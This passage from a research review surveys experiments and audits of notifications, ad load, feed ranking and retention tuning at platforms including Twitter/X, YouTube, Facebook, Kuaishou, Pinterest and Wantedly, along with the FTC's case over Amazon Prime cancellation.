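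Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later change that makes repeated notifications from the same author or about the same kind of content less likely. The company says this significantly reduced daily volume and raised the click rate, but again gives no figures. Total volume can still grow while individual programmes shrink. The Donut's *Social media is trying harder to get your attention* (2024) cites data reported by the *Wall Street Journal* that nearly every major social media app had increased its notifications since July 2023, and that Instagram users got 12 more in January 2024 than in July.

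### Twitter's attempt to plan ahead

Twitter published much fuller results for the notification system mentioned earlier. O'Brien and colleagues modelled how each notification affects a person's response to later ones. They counted how many notifications in a row someone had opened or ignored, which they call a streak. Users of every type were more likely than usual to open the next notification during a streak of opens, and less likely to during a streak of ignored ones.

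This could be a positive feedback loop, in which good notifications build trust and poor ones make people ignore later notifications. But some of the pattern could have other causes. Someone who opens notifications only at weekends, for example, will have long runs of opened and ignored notifications whatever Twitter sends. O'Brien and colleagues therefore assumed that only a fraction κ of the pattern was causal, and tried several values of κ. If people open notifications half as often as usual after ignoring three in a row, a κ of 0.2 means that ignoring those three lowers the chance of an open by only 10%.

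The system then compares the value of sending a notification with the value of waiting. Let p be the chance that the user opens it. Let V₀ be the expected value of all future opens if Twitter sends nothing now, V₊ the value if the user opens this notification and V₋ the value if they ignore it, with later opens counting for less. Sending is worthwhile if

p(1 + V₊) + (1 − p)V₋ > V₀, or p > (V₀ − V₋)/(1 + V₊ − V₋).

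For example, if V₀ is 2, V₊ is 2.1 and V₋ is 1.95, Twitter should send the notification only if the chance of an open is above 4.3%. If ignored notifications did no damage, V₋ would equal V₀ and the system would send every notification.

O'Brien and colleagues tested several versions for 33 days. The table compares them with Twitter's existing system, which used fixed thresholds. The change in total opens follows from the changes in the number sent and the open rate.

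| Version | Sent | Open rate | Total opens | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, usual daily limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +2.8% | +0.41% |
| No filter, limit raised by 2 | +25.0% | −15.5% | +5.6% | +0.50% |
| New system, κ = 0.2, limit raised by 2 | −5.8% | +8.0% | +1.7% | +0.20% |
| New system, κ = 0.4, usual limit | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.5% | −0.34% |

Without a filter, the additional notifications were about a sixth as likely to be opened as the ones Twitter already sent. They still raised the number of daily users, partly because anyone who opens a notification counts as active that day. A system tuned only to maximize daily users would therefore have chosen the version that sent the most notifications.

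In Twitter's 33-day test, the number of people who kept notifications on didn't change detectably in any version. People rarely turn notifications off, so a change would be hard to detect in that time. The version that sent 13% fewer notifications lost some daily users, much as time spent fell at first in Facebook's test. That loss didn't become a gain during Twitter's test, which ended too soon to show whether it eventually would have.

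O'Brien and colleagues also report results for each of Twitter's six types of user. Sending every notification produced relatively few extra opens from the two least active types, and the researchers suggest that it could increase churn if those users disliked the notifications they didn't open. The new system did best with some of the less active types. With a raised limit, it did less well with types 1 and 2, the most active, and the researchers thought it needed separate settings for different types. The results therefore suggest that churn is a greater risk among occasional users than among loyal ones.

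### How one channel's notifications affect another's

YouTube viewers who get too many alerts they don't want may turn off notifications for the whole app, which also stops alerts from the channels they watch every day. YouTube's *Fix subscriber notification problems* gives this as the reason for limiting each channel to three notifications per viewer in 24 hours. When YouTube announced a further trial in 2025, it said that creators were losing touch with "even their most engaged viewers", as quoted in Tubefilter's *YouTube is making its notifications work better for creators*.

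YouTube made the change permanent in April 2026. According to PPC Land's *YouTube stops push notifications for inactive subscribers in new rollout*, the change affects people who have asked for all of a channel's notifications, haven't watched the channel for about a month, and have recently received at least one notification from it but responded to none. They stop getting lock-screen alerts on their phones but can still find the notifications in the app. The alerts resume if they watch anything from the channel.

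YouTube says, without giving numbers, that fewer people turned off notifications during the trial, both for individual channels and for the whole app. This supports the idea that unwanted messages can cut people off from ones they value, but it isn't evidence that the people who respond most get too many, because the rule doesn't affect them. The rule could also create a small feedback loop, since a subscriber who relied on alerts to learn about new videos may not watch without them, and the alerts resume only if the subscriber watches.

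### Facebook users who never saw ads

If ads slowly wear people down, the damage should be easiest to see in those who have had them for years. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost free of ads from the day they joined. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, compared 13,449 of them with 39,717 ordinary users in 13 countries. (Five of the seven researchers worked at Meta during the study.)

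Researchers asked Facebook users whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum, from $5 to $100 in the United States. The offers were real for a small random share of people, so respondents had a reason to answer honestly. The median value placed on a month of Facebook was $31.04 for people who saw ads and $31.95 for people who didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from $3.06 less for those with ads to $1.25 more.

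People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. Measuring time therefore led to a different conclusion from measuring value, as it could in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may simply take people to other sites.

They also divided users into thirds by tenure and by time spent. Long-standing users and heavy users valued Facebook more than others did, but within each third, people with and without ads gave similar answers. This is some of the most direct evidence available on loyal users, and it gives no sign that years of ordinary advertising had made the service worth less to them. But a modest difference is easier to miss in these smaller groups.

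A larger gap is that the survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the past 30 days. Suppose five people value Facebook at $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 a month, with a median of $30. Ads then reduce the value by $6 for each of them, and the first person leaves because Facebook is now worth only $4 to them. The median among the remaining four is $29, so a survey of them would find a loss of $1, although each of them had lost $6. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare value and time but not how many people in each group had left, so they can't rule this out.

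### When people prefer more ads

*Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (Sahni and Zhang, 2020) reports an experiment on 3.3 million US users of a search engine. One group saw the usual ads and the other saw fewer or less prominent ones, a reduction Brynjolfsson and colleagues put at 17%. The people who saw less advertising went on to use the search engine less, especially if they also used a competitor.

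Sahni and Zhang think the ads were useful because they told people about things that the ordinary results missed. Newer websites were more likely to advertise, and search engines may take time to learn that a new site is good.

The experiment measured how much people searched, not how they felt, though other researchers have described the users with more ads as more satisfied. The researchers who ran it left out frequent users because a software error had put them into the two groups in a way that wasn't properly random, so the results don't cover the most loyal users.

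### What could explain the different results

Some of the disagreement disappears when the results are put on the same scale. On Pandora, a 1% change in the number of ads changed listening by about 0.07% in the long run. In the Facebook holdout, users who saw almost no ads spent about 10% more time on the site, or roughly 0.1% for each 1% of ads removed. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from an experiment run without Facebook's involvement. In it, 1,810 US users installed a browser extension that hid 82% of ads for one group. Time on Facebook rose by 6%, or 0.07% for each 1% of ads hidden. In all three cases, people used the service slightly less when they saw more ads.

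The quality of ads seems to matter more than their number. For another group, the extension replaced their ads with the same number of ads Facebook had chosen for other people. In the long run, these users spent 13% less time on the site, a bigger change than hiding most of the ads had caused. Neither change affected how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks. About half the participants may have dropped out by the end of the 19 weeks, though dropout rates were similar across groups. Still, the result fits Google's finding that poor ads put people off later ones, and it could explain why relevant search ads were welcome. Audio ads are harder to make welcome because they interrupt a song whether or not the listener is interested.

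The amount of advertising matters too, and each experiment covers only part of the range. People might like a few relevant ads, tolerate some more and resent a large number. The search experiment removed about a sixth of the ads, while Google halved the ads on its mobile pages, so both changes could have improved matters from different starting points. The straight-line relationship in Pandora's experiment covers averages of 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour and may not hold at 10. The Facebook holdout compares almost no ads with the normal number, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their result to heavier advertising.

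The experiments also differ in whom they measure. Sigerson and colleagues point out that short tests include too many very active users, because someone who doesn't visit during the test never enters it. Surveys of current users leave out people who have left. Pandora's design avoided much of this by keeping people in the results after they stopped listening and counting their hours as zero. If the company had looked only at those still listening in the final month, it would have missed the departures that accounted for 40% of the lost hours.

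## Experiments that change what a feed shows or what it is tuned for

Ads and notifications are added to what a recommender picks. When a company changes the picks themselves, it also changes the data the recommender learns from, so a brief change could still have effects after the company undoes it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an apparent example from a randomised experiment on one of China's largest short-video services.

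### A sleep campaign that kept people up

The service has more than 400 million daily users, and a typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day. In 2022, the service got 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. From April 29 to May 6, it promoted these reminders to a random 10% of its users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a fixed amount to each reminder's score, which made it more likely to appear. The boost stopped once a person had received one reminder, so the campaign directly changed at most one video per person.

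Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others, all of whom had used the app on the first day. About 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, as did 2.3% of the control group, who could still get one through the ordinary ranking. During the campaign, the treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more time on it overall.

The extra use continued after the campaign ended. (These figures come from weekly totals, so they differ slightly from the daily ones for the campaign itself.)

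| Weeks after the campaign | Night-time use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (campaign) | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 | +3.6% | no detectable change |

The rise in night-time use is very unlikely to be due to chance in any of these weeks. The lasting rise in total use is less certain, because it was significant only at the 10% level in three of the six weeks after the campaign.

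Most of the treated group never got a reminder, so the effect on those who did must have been far larger than the group's average. Luo and colleagues estimate that night-time use rose by 93% among people who got a reminder only because of the boost. That is a very large effect for one video of under 30 seconds, and they acknowledge that their results look unusually large compared with those of other platform experiments.

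### How one video could have a lasting effect

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, and that the campaign corrected this. The recommender had rarely shown these users such videos, so it had little data that could reveal the error. Small amounts of new data may not change what it recommends, because retraining and policy changes are costly.

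In their model, the system's estimate of a user's taste is m, the true taste is θ, and both lie between 0 and 1. After new evidence with weight ω, the estimate becomes

new m = (1 − ω)m + ωθ,

but the system changes its recommendations only if the estimate has moved by more than some threshold. Suppose m is 0.5, θ is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary use provides weak evidence, say ω = 0.2, which moves the estimate by 0.08, so nothing changes. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2 and the system starts to treat the user's taste as 0.7. It keeps doing so after the boost has gone.

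Nobody outside the company could watch the recommender retrain, so the evidence for this chain is indirect. Part of the evidence is timing, since the reminders' effect should have faded soon after people stopped seeing them if it was just due to novelty. The mix of recommended videos also changed beyond celebrity videos. Games took up 3.9% more of the treated group's recommendations than of the control group's, both during the campaign and over the next eight weeks, while the share of videos about cars and books shrank. The categories that gained most tended to be ones that celebrity fans already saw a lot of.

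Luo and colleagues found that people watched a larger share of the videos they were offered in nearly every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. If the reminders had instead worked as advertisements for celebrities and related entertainment, the increase should have been concentrated in those categories. Time spent on live streams, which the boosted ranking didn't cover, stayed the same, so the reminders probably didn't just make people fonder of the app.

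Some of the evidence fits the explanation less well. Celebrity videos gained 1.5% in share during the campaign but only 0.6% afterwards, even though the system had supposedly learned that these people like celebrities. The recommender also takes the time of day into account, and the published shares are daily averages. If night-time feeds contain more games, people who had got used to staying up would see more games over the day even if the system had learned nothing new about them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a brief change can have effects lasting weeks than that retraining caused those effects.

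If retraining was the cause, the true effect may be larger than the measured one. The recommender pools data from all users, so some of what it learned from the treated group could have changed the control group's feeds too.

### Who stayed up later

Luo and colleagues expected the recommender to learn most about people who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content. They divided users into fifths by how much of it the system had recommended to them before the campaign. During the campaign, the share of celebrity content did not rise in the highest fifth. It rose by 1.1% in the second-highest, 1.7% in the third-highest, and 0.6% in the two lowest. This matches their prediction, but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

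They give no results by tenure or total activity, but they report separately on the roughly one-third of the sample who hadn't used the app at night in the week before the campaign. Night-time use in this group fell by about 2%, a marginally significant drop, so the overall increase must have come from people who were already using the app at night. The reminder may have slightly discouraged night-time use among people without the habit while giving people who had it more reason to stay up.

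Luo and colleagues think the recommender got better at matching people with videos, since people chose to watch more of what it showed them. But the company had said it wanted people to sleep, partly because too much late-night use could eventually drive them away. By that standard the campaign backfired, as did the phone company's calls, which raised churn.

Both readings could be right, since people can enjoy their videos more and still be worse off because they lose sleep. A rise in the share of videos watched could also mean that the feed had become more "moreish" in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense. Luo and colleagues didn't measure well-being and call the effect on it an open question. They also don't report how many people left, and eight weeks may be too short for tiredness to make anyone quit.

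### Turning X's algorithm on and off

A recommender can also have lasting effects through its users' own choices. In 2023, users of the social network X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. They ran the study without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed it.

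About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Among them, switching to the algorithmic feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Of those who switched, 82.1% said they were using X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching in either direction had no detectable effect on well-being.

The other participants started on the algorithmic feed. Switching it off lowered their engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The two estimates are too imprecise to show whether turning the algorithm on and off had different-sized effects on engagement. The asymmetry was clearer in political opinions. Some became more conservative when people switched the algorithm on, but didn't become less conservative when others switched it off.

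Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and they start following some of those accounts, whose posts then appear in their chronological feed too. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed than those who never switched. This figure is based on the few hundred participants who let the researchers record their feeds. Switching the algorithm off didn't lead people to unfollow the accounts they had found through it.

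The explanation isn't certain, because the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may have differed in ways that affected their responses. The researchers never switched a feed on and then off for the same people. They also relied mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and about 85% said they had.

Participants who had chosen the chronological feed used X slightly more often than the others, so the algorithm could still raise engagement among fairly regular users. But everyone in the study used X at least several times a month, and the sample was too small to reliably compare more active users with less active ones. The study didn't measure how many people left X.

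If follows do carry the algorithm's influence forward, a common kind of holdout test could underestimate a recommender's total effect. When a company turns off its recommender for some long-standing users, it compares two groups that the recommender has already shaped for years. Facebook's ad holdout avoided this problem by showing some people no ads from the day they joined.

### Tuning for return visits at Kuaishou

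A natural response to these problems is to tune for retention instead of clicks. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes an early large test of this idea by Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service.

Kuaishou already had models that predicted eight responses to each video, such as how long a person would watch and whether they would like, share or comment. A video's score is a weighted sum of these predictions. The new system chooses the weights afresh each time the app requests more videos, using reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Its aim is to minimise

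T₁ + 0.95T₂ + 0.95²T₃ + …,

where T₁ is the time between the end of this visit and the start of the next, T₂ is the gap after that, and so on. For someone who always returns after 12 hours, the sum is 240 hours. For someone who returns after eight, it is 160.

The time until someone returns is a very noisy signal because it depends on many things unrelated to the videos, such as work and weekends. Cai and colleagues therefore compare each return time with a predicted one. They also train separate versions of the system for highly active and less active users, because the most active users return so quickly that they would otherwise dominate the learning. The system also gets some reward for watch time, likes and other immediate responses.

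In a live test, Cai and colleagues compared the new system with an automatic search for good weights. The differences grew slowly for 80 days and then quickly until about day 100. By then, people with the new system opened the app 0.45% more often, and the system had 0.2% more daily users. The share of users who returned the next day was 0.053% higher, or about five extra people for every 10,000 who would have returned anyway. The share who returned a week later was 0.063% higher.

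Cai and colleagues say that even a 0.01% change in retention is statistically significant on a service of this size. A later test on Kuaishou tuned the feed for lasting relationships between viewers and video makers and raised weekly retention by 0.021%, which *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes as highly significant.

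These improvements are real but too small to suggest that tuning for retention would prevent much of the churn on a service like this. The 2023 test also compared two whole methods, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new target. Cai and colleagues trained separate versions for more and less active people but report only overall averages.

### A retention signal that failed occasional users

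Pinterest, where people collect images called Pins, has published separate results for regular and occasional users. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for things people do in a single day that predict lasting use. They studied users who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use Pinterest on at least three days in each of the following two weeks.

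Saving Pins and exploring related ones in depth were good signs. Browsing lightly across many topics was a bad sign once the researchers accounted for how much people had seen, although it had looked like a good one before that adjustment. They turned several such signals into targets for the feed and tested each for three to four weeks. A "successful session" is a visit with at least one meaningful action, such as a save or a search. Pinterest sorts people into core and non-core users by their behaviour, including how often they engage.

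| Target added | Successful sessions: core | Successful sessions: non-core | Time spent: core | Time spent: non-core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Fewer Pins opened and quickly abandoned | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

Core users gained on every measure, although the researchers had picked the signals by studying people who barely used the service. This is some evidence against the worry that a company can win over occasional users only by making the service worse for regular ones. But the results are averages over a few weeks, and they measure use rather than satisfaction.

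The second target in the table failed on its first launch. The system then counted it against a Pin if anyone opened it and left within a second without doing anything further. Overall results for the main feed improved, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement falling among non-core users. People were also using other parts of Pinterest less. Wang and colleagues found that half a second was a better cutoff for non-core users, who were more likely than core users to do something useful after a very short look. The figures in the table come from the corrected version, which increased the numbers of daily and weekly users in both groups.

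This resembles the danger in Ma's model, in which a change looks good on average while driving some users away, but here the occasional users were worse off. The company found the problem because it kept measuring after the launch and looked at the two groups separately.

Increasing a behavior that predicts retention may have only a weak effect on retention. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month Pinterest test, with about 12 million people in each group, in which engineers tuned recommendations to encourage people to return to Pins they had saved. Clicks on saved Pins during return visits rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, but the number of active users rose by only 0.08%.

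### Helping job seekers whom recruiters overlook

The Japanese company Wantedly tried to reduce churn more directly on its job-matching service, where recruiters browse recommended candidates and message the ones they like. Its old system ranked candidates by the chance of a match. This left many candidates with few messages, and those candidates were more likely to leave. The new version raised the scores of reasonably promising candidates who had recently received fewer than three messages. The boost was smaller for those who already appeared near the top of many recruiters' lists.

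*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* reports a test from November 10 to December 8, 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. The analysis covered roughly 20,000 recently active job seekers on each side, meaning those active in the four weeks before the test. Those who didn't log in during the test were counted as having churned. The odds of churn were 0.957 times as high with the new version. For example, if 20% of people would have left under the old version, 19.3% would leave under the new one.

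The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.128). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.90 to 1.01 for the odds ratio, so the change could have cut the odds of churn by a tenth or done nothing. The same job seeker could also appear to recruiters in both groups, which makes the groups harder to compare. Among job seekers who appeared to only one group, the odds ratio was similar (0.948) but even less certain.

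Users who already received many messages had the most to lose, since the new ranking gave some of their exposure to others. Their odds ratio for leaving was 1.015 (p = 0.893), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about an 18% fall in the odds to a 26% rise. The test was far too small to show whether the change harmed these users.

The researchers acknowledge that a shortage of messages predicted churn but wasn't shown to cause it. Somebody with an unusual career or little interest in moving might get few messages and leave anyway, and ranking them higher wouldn't help much.

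### People who stay without being satisfied

Even a system that raised retention might not make its users happier. Cai and colleagues write that retention "reflects user satisfaction", but they didn't survey anyone to check. People also return out of habit, because their friends are on a service, or because leaving is difficult. Retention is therefore another proxy, though it is closer than a click to what a company wants.

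The sleep campaign is an example. If someone who normally opens an app at breakfast and in the evening also starts opening it at 2 a.m., one long gap between visits becomes two shorter ones. A system like Kuaishou's would count that as an improvement. It could not distinguish a person who came back because the videos were excellent from one who came back because they couldn't sleep.

Companies can also raise retention without improving the service. The *Amended Complaint* (2023) by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, alleges that Amazon designed the cancellation process for Prime, its paid membership programme, to thwart people who wanted to leave. Amazon's internal name for the process was "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The complaint also alleges that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected simpler versions because these hurt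 its profits.

According to Vice, the lawsuit says that cancelling an Amazon membership involved four pages, six clicks and 15 options, whereas joining took one or two clicks. Vice also cites internal documents, obtained by the news site Insider, which recorded a 14% fall in cancellations after Amazon introduced this process. If 5% of members had been cancelling each month, the average member would have stayed for 20 months. A 14% fall would reduce that rate to 4.3% and lengthen the average stay to just over 23 months, and a retention chart would look the same if the service had improved instead.

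Amazon agreed to settle in September 2025, and the FTC announced a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people affected by unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation. The settlement also requires Amazon to let people cancel easily, by the same method they used to sign up. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, according to FOX 13 News' *Amazon to pay $2.5B for tricking customers into Prime memberships, FTC alleges*. The company said it had already made the required changes, some of them years earlier, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

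The FTC's allegations concern managers' decisions, not automatic tuning. But software that could adjust a cancellation page solely to increase retention might well produce something similar, since each extra step would make a few more people give up. An email system that could move or shrink its unsubscribe link might do the same.

This also makes it harder to study loyal users. If a company makes cancelling difficult, some of its longest-term customers will be people who have tried to leave or who never realised they had joined. A study that defines loyalty by tenure alone would count them among the most loyal.

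## Logs, audits and surveys of systems in use

Surveys can help distinguish satisfied users from those who stay out of habit or can't work out how to cancel. Researchers can do this without the company's help by recording what a service shows people and comparing it with what they say they want. Such an audit can reveal a mismatch in a system running normally, but it is much less useful for explaining the mismatch, because nobody has changed anything to see what happens.

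### What Twitter users thought of their own feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 US users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's usual feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. Separately, the researchers used Twitter's API to fetch the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Among other questions, they answered whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter, with "yes" scored as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

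On average, the engagement-ranked tweets scored 0.023 higher than the chronological ones, as if about two tweets in every 100 had moved from "indifferent" to "yes". But political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed scored 0.065 lower than those in the chronological feed, as if six or seven in every 100 had moved from "yes" to "indifferent". Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 and p = 0.005).

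Twitter's own A/B tests had already shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed. The ranking therefore increased use, but by users' own account it barely improved the feed and made the political part worse. Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts this kind of gap between use and value, though the gap here was small.

Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked feed, and anger rose the most. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three to fall, because companies test their feeds for retention and people return to things that make them feel good.

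They also simulated a feed tuned to what people said they wanted, by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the 20 or so that person had rated. This feed contained less anger and less political hostility. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want may produce a calmer feed that is also more one-sided. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement, so it can't show what a company could do with all the tweets available to it.

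The participants all used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts, so the results describe fairly regular users. Milli and colleagues break the results down by demographic group but not by tenure, and they didn't track participants to see who left. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people find some of the accounts they follow through the algorithm, as the randomised experiment on X showed. And because the audit collected each feed and the opinions on it at about the same time, it can't show whether the mismatch was growing, as it would in a positive feedback loop.

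### How angry replies could steer a feed

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of X, proposes a specific feedback loop. In autumn 2024, the researchers asked 715 US users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and personal security. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts in those users' feeds. For each person, they compared the survey ranking of values with the feed ranking, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

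Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. X's algorithm promoted some of these posts in the main feed, and the values it favoured had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own. The table shows how this differed by party, and how well people's reactions matched their values.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
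|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

In the study, likes and reposts fitted people's values well, but replies fitted them less well because people often reply to argue. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) therefore overstates the study's finding when it says that people engage more with posts they disagree with.

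Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded interactions, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose one post has a 6% chance of a like and almost no chance of a reply, while another has a 3% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply. Counting only these two reactions, the first post scores 0.06 and the second scores 0.03 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.084, so the second ranks higher even though the user is half as likely to like it. If the user then replies to complain, the system predicts a higher chance that this user will reply to similar posts and shows more of them.

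Epstein and colleagues think this may explain the gap between the parties, because Democrats were more likely to reply to posts that clashed with their values. They also say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. Their evidence for it is thin. The data on reactions cover 961 interactions by 149 people over 24 hours, which would include only about 65 replies if 6.8% of the interactions were replies. They did not track whether people's feeds changed after they replied.

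Another possible explanation is that X promotes the same kinds of posts to everyone. The study appears to estimate what X promotes once for the whole sample, not separately for each person. By that estimate, X promotes posts about following rules, security and tradition, and demotes posts about caring and protecting nature. A system that did this for everyone would fit Democrats' values less well even if no one's replies affected their own feed. The algorithm may have been learning from reactions across the whole site, which were also closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats'. In a second round of data, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans (0.04) and negative for Democrats (−0.20).

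The best support for the loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded to the study in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said that the part of the algorithm that predicts replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that X knew angry replies led people to see more of it. The company had since given predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier published no data, but the post is an insider's admission that replies fed the loop.

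It is less clear whether any of this drives people away. Epstein and colleagues didn't measure churn, and they report results by party but not by tenure or activity. Participants believed, on average, that the algorithm slightly favoured their own values, so the mismatch was larger than they realised. They may not leave over a mismatch they haven't noticed.

### Working out which reactions to trust

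If replies are a poor sign of what people value, a company needs some basis for giving them less weight. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used a button that let Twitter users ask to see a kind of tweet less often. They assumed that people almost never value a tweet on which they press this button, and used that assumption to estimate how much each of the other reactions, such as replies, reveals about what people value.

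As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose people press the button on 1% of the tweets they don't value and never on those they do. If they press it on 0.4% of the tweets they reply to, then they don't value about 40% of those tweets. If they press it on 0.1% of the tweets they repost, the share is only 10%. The full model also accounts for links between reactions, such as having to click on a tweet before replying to it, and estimates the chance that someone values a tweet given everything they did with it.

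In the model, which was fitted to data from millions of Twitter users, a repost was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click. The later results from X on reposts and replies agree with this. But the method relies heavily on the button. A person who enjoys an argument, has never found the button, or gets fed up and closes the app without pressing anything will look satisfied with everything that provokes a reply.

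### What Meta's survey measures

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in Facebook's short-video feed. Every day, Facebook asks users in a random share of viewing sessions to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Engineers converted the ratings to yes or no and trained a small model to predict them.

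Meta gets thousands of answers a day from the survey, but far more clicks. Because the answers are relatively few, the small model uses the main ranking system's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like, as its inputs. It only has to learn which combinations of these predictions go with a good rating, and it can then estimate ratings for people who never saw the survey. The feed modestly boosts videos with a high estimate and demotes those with a low one.

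Meta compared the new model with its older rules for guessing people's interests.

| Measure | What it means | Old rules | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the predicted matches that users called a match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Share of the videos users called a match that the system had predicted | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

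Social Media Today reported that the alignment of Meta's recommendations with users' interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%. The first figure is the old rules' precision, and the second appears to be the new model's accuracy. Like for like, precision rose by about 15 percentage points and accuracy by 12.

Together, these three figures imply that people found about 39% of the feed interesting, as measured by the share of rated videos they called a match. Out of 1,000 such videos, the old rules would have picked about 370 and been right about 178 of them, while the new model would have picked about 410 and been right about 260. The old rules were a weak baseline, since always predicting "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than they were.

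In an A/B test on more than 10 million people, Meta's new model raised the number of high ratings by 5.4%, cut low ratings by 6.84% and increased total engagement by 5.2%. It is encouraging that stated interest and use improved together. But Meta trained the model to predict these ratings, so they are not an independent check that people were better off. The company says retention also improved but gives no figure, and it doesn't report results by how long people had used the service.

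### Whether a matching video brings people back

Other researchers at Meta tested whether answers to that question predict who returns. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three survey questions in a video feed across 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. They asked people whether the video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like it.

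The researchers built a model to predict whether someone would come back and watch videos the next day. Using only past activity and other records, it was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83.0%, while adding the answer about interests (78.2%) or time (78.0%) made no significant difference. Among people with little past activity, the answer about returning raised accuracy from 73.0% to 76.0%, and the other two answers again made no significant difference.

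So a video can match someone's interests without making them any more likely to return, and Meta's other survey measures only the match. The question about returning also has a weakness, because people who open the app every morning may say they are likely to return whatever they have just watched. Their answers would then predict the next day's visit very well but depend little on the video. Bakhshi and colleagues controlled for four weeks of past activity, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all.

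In a 14-day A/B test, adjusting the ranking with predicted answers raised visits per person by 0.03%, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.06%. It also reduced the number of times people marked a video as "not interested" by 2.6%. Two weeks is too short to show whether reducing irritation makes people keep using the service for longer.

### Who doesn't answer

Users can skip these surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Both Meta teams gave extra weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond. Bakhshi and colleagues matched respondents to everyone else on age, region, tenure and activity, among other things.

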